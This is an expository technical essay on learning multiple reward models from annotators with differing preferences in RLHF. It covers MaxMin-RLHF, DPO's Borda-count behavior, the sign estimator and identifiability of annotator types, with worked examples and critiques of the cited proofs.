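# Learning several reward models from mixed annotators and training one policy that is fair to them

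## Learning a reward from comparisons when annotators differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those picks to score any response, and further training then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and its procedure has since become standard.

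The recipe uses a single reward model, which can represent only one ranking of the responses, but annotators often disagree about which response is better. One remedy is to assume that annotators fall into a few types, that those of the same type share a reward function, and that each annotator's type is unrecorded. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) combines two stages. It fits one reward model per type with an expectation-maximization algorithm, then trains one language model to raise the reward of whichever type is worst off. The paper also gives a lower bound on what a minority loses under a single reward model.

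### From comparisons to a reward

A preference comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator chose, the response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected, and, if it was recorded, an identifier for the annotator. Researchers learn scores from comparisons because asking annotators for scores directly works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and asked them to pick the best of four texts instead. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt.

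To get from picks to scores one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

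When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The same formula follows if every annotator adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and picks the response with the larger total. In this interpretation, annotators who choose differently still share one reward function, and their disagreement is noise.

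Fitting the reward model means finding the $r$ under which the recorded picks are most probable, or equivalently minimizing

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences if the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. In practice the reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the level of the rewards, and engineers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. The convention is harmless with one reward model,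 but with several it becomes a problem when anyone wants to compare one type's reward with another's.

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues, labeling their own four-way choices, agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They attributed the disagreement to pairs of similar texts with no clear right answer. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is real difference in taste. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair were alike. Annotators who share one reward function and each pick the better response about 84% of the time would agree with each other at roughly the InstructGPT rate. So would a population with no noise in which 84% always pick one response and 16% always pick the other. In the second population, the fitted reward would treat the minority's stable preference as error.

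There is some evidence that the InstructGPT labelers had fairly similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers whose data the model had trained on. The drop is small, but the labelers were about 40 contractors who had all passed the same screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers. The results could be quite different with a broader pool of annotators.

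When annotators' tastes differ, fitting one reward to all their choices implicitly weighs their preferences against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a hidden social welfare function. This seems right, because the fitted reward combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose.

### From a reward to a policy

RLHF has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the pretrained language model learns to imitate them. In the second, annotators compare the model's responses, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.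 InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third, which needed no human labels.

Researchers call the language model in the third step a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The fine-tuned model from the first step serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

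where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over prompts and over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL penalty is thus a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it trained on. Far from that text, the policy can find responses that score well but that no annotator would like. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation.

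This objective has an exact solution, and much of what follows about types leans on it. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Take the logarithm, solve for $r$, and put the result back into the objective. It becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

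The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two responses change by a factor of $\exp\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$, so when $\beta$ is small, a modest lead in reward makes one response almost certain to be chosen over the other. Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the policy, because the term cancels against $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible response, so practitioners run PPO instead of computing $\pi_r$ directly.

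Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, gets around the sum. Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss in the policy itself:

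$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Its objective is the same as before, with the reward written in terms of the policy, so it has the same problem with mixed annotators.

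### Several types in one set of comparisons

Now suppose there are $K$ types of annotators. Type $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$ and makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the annotators. These shares are called the mixture weights and sum to one. Annotator $i$ has the same type for all $m_i$ of their comparisons, and each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that type's reward. The data include which annotator made each comparison, but not the annotator's type.

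Chakraborty and colleagues built a test case of this kind from film reviews. Eighty percent of their simulated annotators preferred the response with more positive sentiment, regardless of length, and the other 20% preferred the shorter response, regardless of sentiment. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a review and has two continuations, one long and glowing, the other short and lukewarm. If, to use illustrative numbers, a majority annotator picks the long one 90% of the time and a minority annotator picks it 10% of the time, the true reward gap in favor of the long response is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority.

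The long response wins $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the pooled picks. A single reward model fits this with a gap of about 1.05, which matches neither type's gap. If the reference policy was equally likely to produce either response, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives the long one 74% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds in favor of the long response are about 35,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the short one. The conflict in this example is mild, because a short and glowing response would have pleased everyone. In other cases, no single response can give every type what it wants.

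A mixture model keeps the two gaps apart. Its likelihood, meaning the probability of all the recorded picks given the weights and the reward functions, is

$$L(\eta, r_1,\dots,r_K) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{n}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^{w}_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^{l}_{ij})\big).$$

The product over one annotator's comparisons sits inside the sum over types. For each type, we multiply the probabilities of all that annotator's picks, then average the products over types with the weights $\eta_k$. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, derive their fitting procedure from this form. Fang and colleagues, in their survey of the statistics literature, write the mixture for one comparison at a time, with the sum over types innermost. This is correct for a single pick by an unknown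 person, but multiplying it across a whole dataset treats annotators as drawing a new type before every pick.

Suppose an annotator sees three pairs like the film review pair above and picks the short response each time. The sentiment type would do this with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$ and the brevity type with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the correct likelihood is $0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.729 \approx 0.147$. Putting the sum over types inside the product over comparisons gives $0.26^3 \approx 0.018$, about an eighth as much, because it ignores the fact that the same person made all three choices. The probability that this person belongs to the brevity type is 69% after one pick of the short response and over 99% after three. This probability is the annotator's responsibility for the brevity type, and expectation-maximization alternates between computing responsibilities and refitting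 the reward models. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two likelihoods are equal and there is no consistency to exploit. The same holds for a dataset of any size that lacks annotator identifiers.

The formula relies on two assumptions that are easy to miss. First, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the prompts an annotator sees are independent of the annotator's type. If people who like brevity mostly received coding questions, the prompts would be evidence of type, and the likelihood above would omit it. Second, they assume that annotators fall into distinct types. They concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend a small number of types as an approximation long used in psychometrics and economics. That defense is fair, but it means that a fitted type summarizes some annotators' picks and may not match any group its members would recognize.

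The first stage of the method maximizes $L$ to learn $K$ reward functions and their weights. Training $K$ policies, each with the closed form above and its own $r_k$, would leave the problem of choosing one for a new user, who arrives without a type label. Some researchers try to infer the type from a handful of examples, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). The second stage instead trains a single policy for everyone, so it needs a rule that combines the $K$ expected rewards into one objective. Averaging them by $\eta_k$ gives larger types more influence. The max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues does not use the weights in the second stage, so a type with 2% of the annotators counts for as much as one with 60%, provided the first stage found it.

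## Deciding whether one reward model is enough

A mixture of reward models takes more resources to build than a single model, so whether to use one depends on how much a single model gets wrong and for which people.

### What a single reward model learns

Take one pair of responses. Let $p_k$ be the chance that an annotator of type $k$ picks the first response, which then wins a share $\bar p = \sum_k \eta_k p_k$ of the pooled picks. A reward model that gives the first response probability $q$ has an expected loss of

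$$-\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = \bar p$. The single model therefore learns the average of the types' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares, as Chakraborty and colleagues prove in a lemma. The 74% in the film review example is an average of this kind.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume in their lemma that a single Bradley–Terry model can match the annotators' average preference on every pair, but with three or more responses it usually can't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ plus those of $b$ over $c$, and an average of several Bradley–Terry models usually breaks this rule. Suppose an 80% majority prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, each with probability 0.9, and a 20% minority has the reverse preferences. The pool then prefers $a$ to $b$, and $b$ to $c$, 74% of the time each. A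 single reward that matches both figures predicts 89% for $a$ over $c$, but the true figure is 79%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be one itself.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the result more intuitively in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that rewards are linear in fixed features of the responses, that queries in use have the same distribution as those in training, and that the deployed system chooses between two responses with the fitted probability. Each annotator's expected welfare is then exactly the same as if the system picked a random annotator for each query and gave that person's choice. A type that makes up 20% of annotators would decide about one query in five. That type does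 much worse once reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ turns a 74% probability into near certainty, so much of the harm to a minority comes from the optimization that follows the averaging.

### The "impossibility" theorem and its proof

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower bound on what a type loses. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for the KL-penalized objective with type $u$'s reward, $\pi_u$ for the policy that maximizes it, and $\pi^*$ for the policy trained on the single reward. The difference $F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi^*)$ is the alignment gap: how much worse off type $u$ is than with a policy trained for it alone. The theorem is

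$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}.$$

It assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, where types differ only in their weights $\phi$. The share $\eta_u$ and the penalty strength $\beta$ have their usual meanings. The other symbols are:

- $D$, an upper limit on the length of any feature vector $\psi(x,y)$.
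- $\lambda_\psi$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi$, where the rows of $\Psi$ are the feature vectors. It is zero if some change in the weights would leave every reward the same.
- $L_\pi = 1/c$, where $c$ is a floor on the probability that the policies give to any response.
- $\epsilon$, a measure of how unusual type $u$'s preferences are. Let $d(u,j)$ be the total variation distance between two types' choice probabilities, which for a single pair is the absolute difference in their chances of picking the first response. Then $\epsilon = d(u,j) - \max_{k\neq u} d(k,j)$ for some reference type $j$.

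With two types, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is 0.8 in the film example. With more types, it is positive only if $u$ is further from $j$ than every other type is. A type whose preferences lie between those of two others may get no bound, however small its share. In the proof, "minority" means the type with the most distant preferences, whatever its size.

The proof begins with the reward model. By the triangle inequality, the distance from type $u$'s choice probabilities to the average is at least $d(u,j)$ minus the distance from the average to $j$, and the latter is at most $\sum_k \eta_k d(k,j)$. Together these give a distance of at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. In the film example the distance is $|0.10 - 0.74| = 0.64$, which is $0.8 \times 0.8$. Bradley–Terry probabilities change by at most $4D$ times the change in the weights, so

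$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

This is Lemma 1 of the paper, and it holds whenever the single model can fit the average.

The argument then moves from weights to policies. The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave, so the gap is at least half the squared distance between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_u$. A bound on the slope of the logarithm converts that into a distance between log-probabilities, which the closed form for the best policy converts into rewards divided by $\beta$. Finally, $\lambda_\psi$ converts rewards into weights, and Lemma 1 gives the lower bound.

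The gap depends on $\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|^2$, so the term from Lemma 1 has to be squared, which gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2/(16D^2)$. Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly square only the denominator. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\eta_u = 0.2$, the numerator should be 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.32.

The conversion from policies to rewards also omits the normalizing constants. The closed form gives

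$$\log \pi^* - \log \pi_u = \frac{r^* - r_u}{\beta} - \log\frac{Z^*}{Z_u},$$

and the proof drops the last term. This matters because adding 5 to all of type $u$'s rewards leaves its best policy unchanged but can make $r^* - r_u$ much larger. Subtracting each feature's average over the responses to a prompt before computing the eigenvalue fixes the problem. Two smaller slips concern constants: the strength of the concavity is $\beta$ rather than 1, and $L_\pi$ should enter squared. With these repairs, and with $\tilde\lambda$ for the eigenvalue after centering, the bound for a single prompt is

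$$\frac{\tilde\lambda\,\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2}{32\,\beta L_\pi^2 D^2}.$$

The repaired bound is still positive for an outlying type if $\tilde\lambda$ is positive, and it still grows as that type's share shrinks. But it is extremely loose. The rewriting of the objective that produced the closed form also shows that the gap is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_u)$. In the film example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the minority's gap is 1.16, while the repaired bound is below 0.001.

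A more serious problem is that the theorem measures distance from a type's own best policy. When two types have different best policies, no shared policy can match both, so any shared policy, including one trained by max-min, leaves at least one type with a gap. In the film example, the single-reward policy leaves the minority a gap of 1.16 and the majority a gap of 0.10. The max-min policy, with both types' rewards centered on zero, would give each response half the time and leave each type a gap of 0.51. This is better for the minority and worse for the majority, but the theorem does not imply it, because the theorem puts no upper limit on the gap under max-min. A gap of this kind arises whenever types with different best policies share one policy, however many reward models were used to train it, although Chakraborty and colleagues present the result as an impossibility for single-reward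 RLHF.

### How accuracy divides between majority and minority

The paper's experiments are better evidence against the single reward model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. One group chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the pooled choices at each of four ratios of majority to minority annotators and tested how well it predicted each group's choices.

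| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy comes as the ratio of majority to minority annotators rises from 1:1 to 2:1. At 2:1, the minority still makes up a third of the annotators, but the reward model predicts its preferences no better than a coin toss, and the majority gains only six points. The later decline, from 0.488 to 0.420, is less certain because the standard error may be about 0.03. That estimate assumes 250 test comparisons per group, which would explain why all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.004.

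The last column is calculated from the other two. A developer who tracked only pooled accuracy would see 0.686 at 1:1 and 0.689 at 10:1, and would conclude that nothing had changed. (The paper's "total" is the plain mean of the two groups, which does fall, to 0.568.) At 1:1 the model predicts both groups fairly well, presumably because they agree on many pairs despite their opposite instructions. The simulated groups still probably disagree more sharply than most real annotators do, and the simulation covers only one pair of groups. Reward accuracy also doesn't directly measure what users receive, which depends on the trained policy.

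### What DPO optimizes when preferences are mixed

If no single reward can match the pooled picks on every pair, the fit has to compromise. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward, setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each response $y$ gives

$$\sum_{y'} \mathcal D(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mathcal D(y')\,P(y \succ y'),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of alternatives in the dataset and $P$ is the pooled choice probability. The right-hand side is the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a random alternative. This is a normalized Borda count, after the voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats on each ballot. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda counts. DPO minimizes the same loss, written in terms of the policy, and therefore raises the probability of responses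 in Borda order. Shirali and colleagues prove this by adapting a result of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell on RLHF.

Borda order can differ from the order of average reward because a vote records which response a person prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, everyone gives $y_1$ a reward of 0.5. For $y_2$, 90% of people give a slightly higher reward of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give −10. The average reward is therefore higher for $y_1$ (0.5) than for $y_2$ (−0.1), but the pooled annotators choose $y_2$ 56% of the time, so DPO also favors $y_2$.

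The order also depends on the mix of alternatives the developer put in the dataset. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options of 1,519 Pew survey questions. A different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top answer for 136. More data of the same kind would not remove this dependence, even with infinitely many comparisons.

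Departing from average reward does not always hurt minorities. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of annotator who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium length. DPO favors the medium summary, and they criticize this as promoting mediocrity because the long and short summaries have higher average reward. But with the rewards they assign, the medium summary is also the max-min choice, since it is the only length that gives every type some reward.

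### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss function can recover average reward from the same data if the comparisons are anonymous. With at least two responses and two annotator types, no algorithm with a bounded amount of data can beat chance at ranking responses by average reward for every possible set of rewards.

In the film example, the majority's reward gap of 2.2 and the minority's of −2.2 average 1.3 when weighted by share, so the long response is better on average. In a second population with the same shares but gaps of 2.5 and −20, the average is −2.0, so the short response is better on average. The long response wins 74% of the picks in both populations. If every pick comes from a new, unidentified person, the two datasets are statistically identical, and any method must give the same answer for both.

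The proof does not apply when the developer has information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one member of every type judges every pair, and they keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that a unanimous verdict favors $y_2$ are the sum of the types' reward gaps, so DPO on these pairs, with its scale adjusted for the number of types, recovers the policy that maximizes average reward. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text, this raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard every disagreement. A developer who could recruit every type for every pair would already know the types, and could fit a reward model to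 each.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the comparisons anonymous and add an assumption about people instead. They assume that annotators' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Then, for any pair, the response that wins more than half the picks is also the one with higher average utility. Their method looks for the reward function that ranks as many pairs as possible the way the annotators did:

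$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The method changes only the loss in the usual pipeline. Exact maximization is computationally intractable in general, so the method replaces the sign function with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. The resulting reward ranks responses by average utility but does not measure the size of the differences.

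The standard loss gets this order wrong partly because of how it weights people. Aouad and colleagues show that when feature differences are normally distributed, the standard fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of annotators' preference vectors, where each annotator's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they get less weight. This weight falls only about as fast as the preference vector grows, so their influence levels off. Aouad and colleagues' claim that such people drop out of the average in the limit therefore seems too strong. Still, someone who cares ten times as much as another confident annotator has barely more effect on the fit.

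In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini imitated 200 survey respondents judging 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 13% to under 8%. It also beat the expectation-maximization algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF, which improved on the standard fit with two types but did worse with three or five. The data contained five comparisons per simulated annotator, which is little information for a clustering method. Because the target was the average preference, the comparison doesn't show how well either method serves the worst-off type.

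Two types are symmetric around their average only if they are equally large, so any split into a majority and a minority violates the symmetry assumption wherever their rewards differ. With only two responses, the sign estimator and the standard fit always agree, because both favor the response that is picked more often. In the population with a reward gap of −20, both choose the long response. Both also side with the majority in an example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard RLHF, in which 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly oppose it. The sign estimator is an easy improvement for a developer who wants to maximize average utility and has reason to expect symmetric tastes, but it does not protect an outvoted type.

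### Choosing between one model, several policies and a shared policy

A single reward model is enough when annotators mostly agree about which response is better but differ in how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues found this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation and food donation. They found real conflict in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language model responses, where standard RLHF left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than random choice would have. A developer can tell these cases apart by computing the reward model's accuracy for each annotator. If it correctly predicts some people's choices less than 50% of the time, over enough comparisons to rule out luck, then training on that reward works against them. Without annotator identifiers, a developer can neither run this check nor fit annotator types by their consistency, so one model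 is the only choice until they collect better data.

If the types' preferences conflict and the system can find out which type a user belongs to, for instance by asking, the developer should fit a reward model and train a policy for each type. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues best supports this option, because only separate policies can bring every type's alignment gap to zero. But the developer must train several policies, and misclassified users get a policy meant for another type. Shirali and colleagues add that personalization is the wrong aim where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety should outweigh individual taste.

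Fitting types and training one shared policy makes sense when types conflict but users arrive unlabeled, or when everyone has to get the same behavior. Some type will then have a gap, and the welfare rule determines which type that is and how large the gap is. A developer who wants the highest average can, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, average the types' fitted rewards, relabel the comparisons with the result, and run DPO. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off needs a different objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize average welfare subject to a floor for every annotator, and setting the floor as high as everyone can reach at once gives a max-min outcome. On the Community Alignment dataset, average welfare fell as they raised the floor, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of annotators.

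## Collecting comparisons that can reveal the types

Fitting several reward models helps only if the comparisons contain enough information to tell the annotator types apart. Some datasets don't, however many people contribute to them. A population is identifiable from a given kind of data if, with unlimited annotators, no other population would produce the same data. Identifiability depends less on the size of the dataset than on which questions each annotator answers.

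### What one choice per person hides

Chidambaram and colleagues describe a population whose types are invisible. Rewards are again linear in known features, and each annotator's weights form a preference vector. Half of the annotators have the vector $\theta$ and the other half have $-\theta$, so each half likes exactly what the other half dislikes. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the features of two responses. The first response then wins

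$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\theta\cdot\delta) = \tfrac12$$

of the time for every possible pair, because $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$. People with no preferences at all would produce the same data. A developer who collected one choice from each of a billion annotators could not tell the two populations apart.

Opposite preferences cancel in the same way in any population. Write $\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + h(t)$, where $h(t) = \tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$ and $h(-t) = -h(t)$. If preference vectors have density $f$ across the population, then

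$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac12 + \int h(\theta\cdot\delta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\int h(\theta\cdot\delta)\,\big[f(\theta)-f(-\theta)\big]\,d\theta.$$

The data depend only on $f(\theta)-f(-\theta)$, the share of annotators with $\theta$ minus the share with $-\theta$. If 50% of annotators have $\theta$ and 30% have $-\theta$, the difference is 20 points. The data would be the same if 20% had $\theta$, none had $-\theta$, and the 60% whose preferences cancel out had no preferences at all.

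The film review annotators from earlier are not opposites in this sense, because the majority cares only about sentiment and the minority only about length. One choice per person is enough in principle to reveal the types if no type has an exact opposite, no type is wholly indifferent, and features vary freely. Take two equally positive reviews, one much shorter than the other. The sentiment type picks at random and the brevity type picks the shorter one, so at most $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 60\%$ of people choose it, however large the difference in length. A single linear reward that gives any positive weight to brevity would predict a share that approaches 100% as the difference grows.

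This is unreliable because it works only if the reward is linear in known features, and a language model used as a reward model has no such restriction. Such a model could fit the plateau with one reward function in which extra brevity stops mattering after a point. The approach also fails if every long review in the dataset is glowing and every short one is lukewarm, because the two types then have opposite preferences on every pair in the dataset. Even a single type's weights are identifiable only if the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space, according to a theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020).

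A max-min rule needs this hidden information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, and people split evenly between them, but the worst-off person gets 2 from the first and 1 from the second. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove more generally that when people answer without noise, one comparison per person determines the average preference vector but not always how far individual preferences spread around it.

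This result is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average reward, because Ge and colleagues assume that every preference vector has length one and that the developer can find a pair of responses differing in any chosen direction. The first assumption rules out populations like the earlier one, in which a minority had a reward gap of −20.

### Two answers from the same person

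Suppose two equally large types choose response A over response B with probability 0.9 and 0.1. If each annotator answers once, A wins 50% of the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each annotator answers twice, with independent noise, both answers are A in

$$\tfrac12(0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(0.1)^2 = 41\%$$

of cases, compared with 25% under indifference. Another 41% choose B twice, so 82% of annotators repeat their first answer instead of 50%. With 100 annotators the standard error of that share is about four points, so the difference is easy to see.

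The two answers can concern different pairs. In the population split between $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the correlation between answers to two pairs depends on the product $h(\theta\cdot\delta_1)\,h(\theta\cdot\delta_2)$, which has the same value for $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The contributions of the two types therefore add in the correlation, although they cancel in the average.

Asking labelers to repeat comparisons would also show whether the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers came from noise or from different preferences. Labelers who shared one reward and picked the better response 84% of the time would repeat their own answers about 73% of the time, while labelers who split 84 to 16 with no noise would always repeat them.

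Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measurement. For a given question, let $m$ be the chance that a person picks A minus the chance that the same person picks B. Let $\mu$ be the average of $m$ across people and $\tau$ its variance, which measures lasting disagreement. They prove that

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers}) = \tau/2.$$

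In the example, $m$ is 0.8 or −0.8, so $\tau = 0.64$. Two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer 18% of the time, a difference of 32 percentage points.

They also consider a third source of disagreement. Some annotators may have no preference, or may not want to answer, but the form makes them choose anyway. If $\alpha$ is the share of such answers and people resolve them by tossing a fair coin, anonymous binary data determine $\mu$ and leave every combination with

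$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

open. In the film example, where the long response wins 74% of the picks, $\mu = 0.48$ and $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.77. Its true value is 0.41. Repeated answers from the same people reveal $\tau$, and a button for declining to choose reveals $\alpha$. Neither can replace the other.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on synthetic questions where the right action was to average out noise, to personalize, or to ask for more information. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance, while one that also used repeats and abstentions reliably found the right action. The data came from their own model, so the test checks the mathematics and not how people behave. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like a lasting preference.

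A ranking of several responses also links one person's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings into separate pairs, which breaks the link unless the pairs keep a common identifier.

### How many answers a mixture needs

A large $\tau$ shows that people differ persistently, but not how many types there are. The example's two types produce the same 41% as a three-type population in which 32% always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% toss a coin. Even three answers per person to this question would not separate the two populations. With four answers, they differ only slightly, as all four are A for 32.8% of people in the two-type population and 34.3% in the three-type population.

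One way to avoid the problem is to estimate each annotator's preference vector separately. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this is possible if the feature differences in one person's comparisons span the whole feature space, which takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. It also requires knowing that person's choice probability on each pair, and a single choice gives only a noisy estimate of it. Because a realistic reward model has very many features, they conclude that this approach would take an impractical number of binary comparisons.

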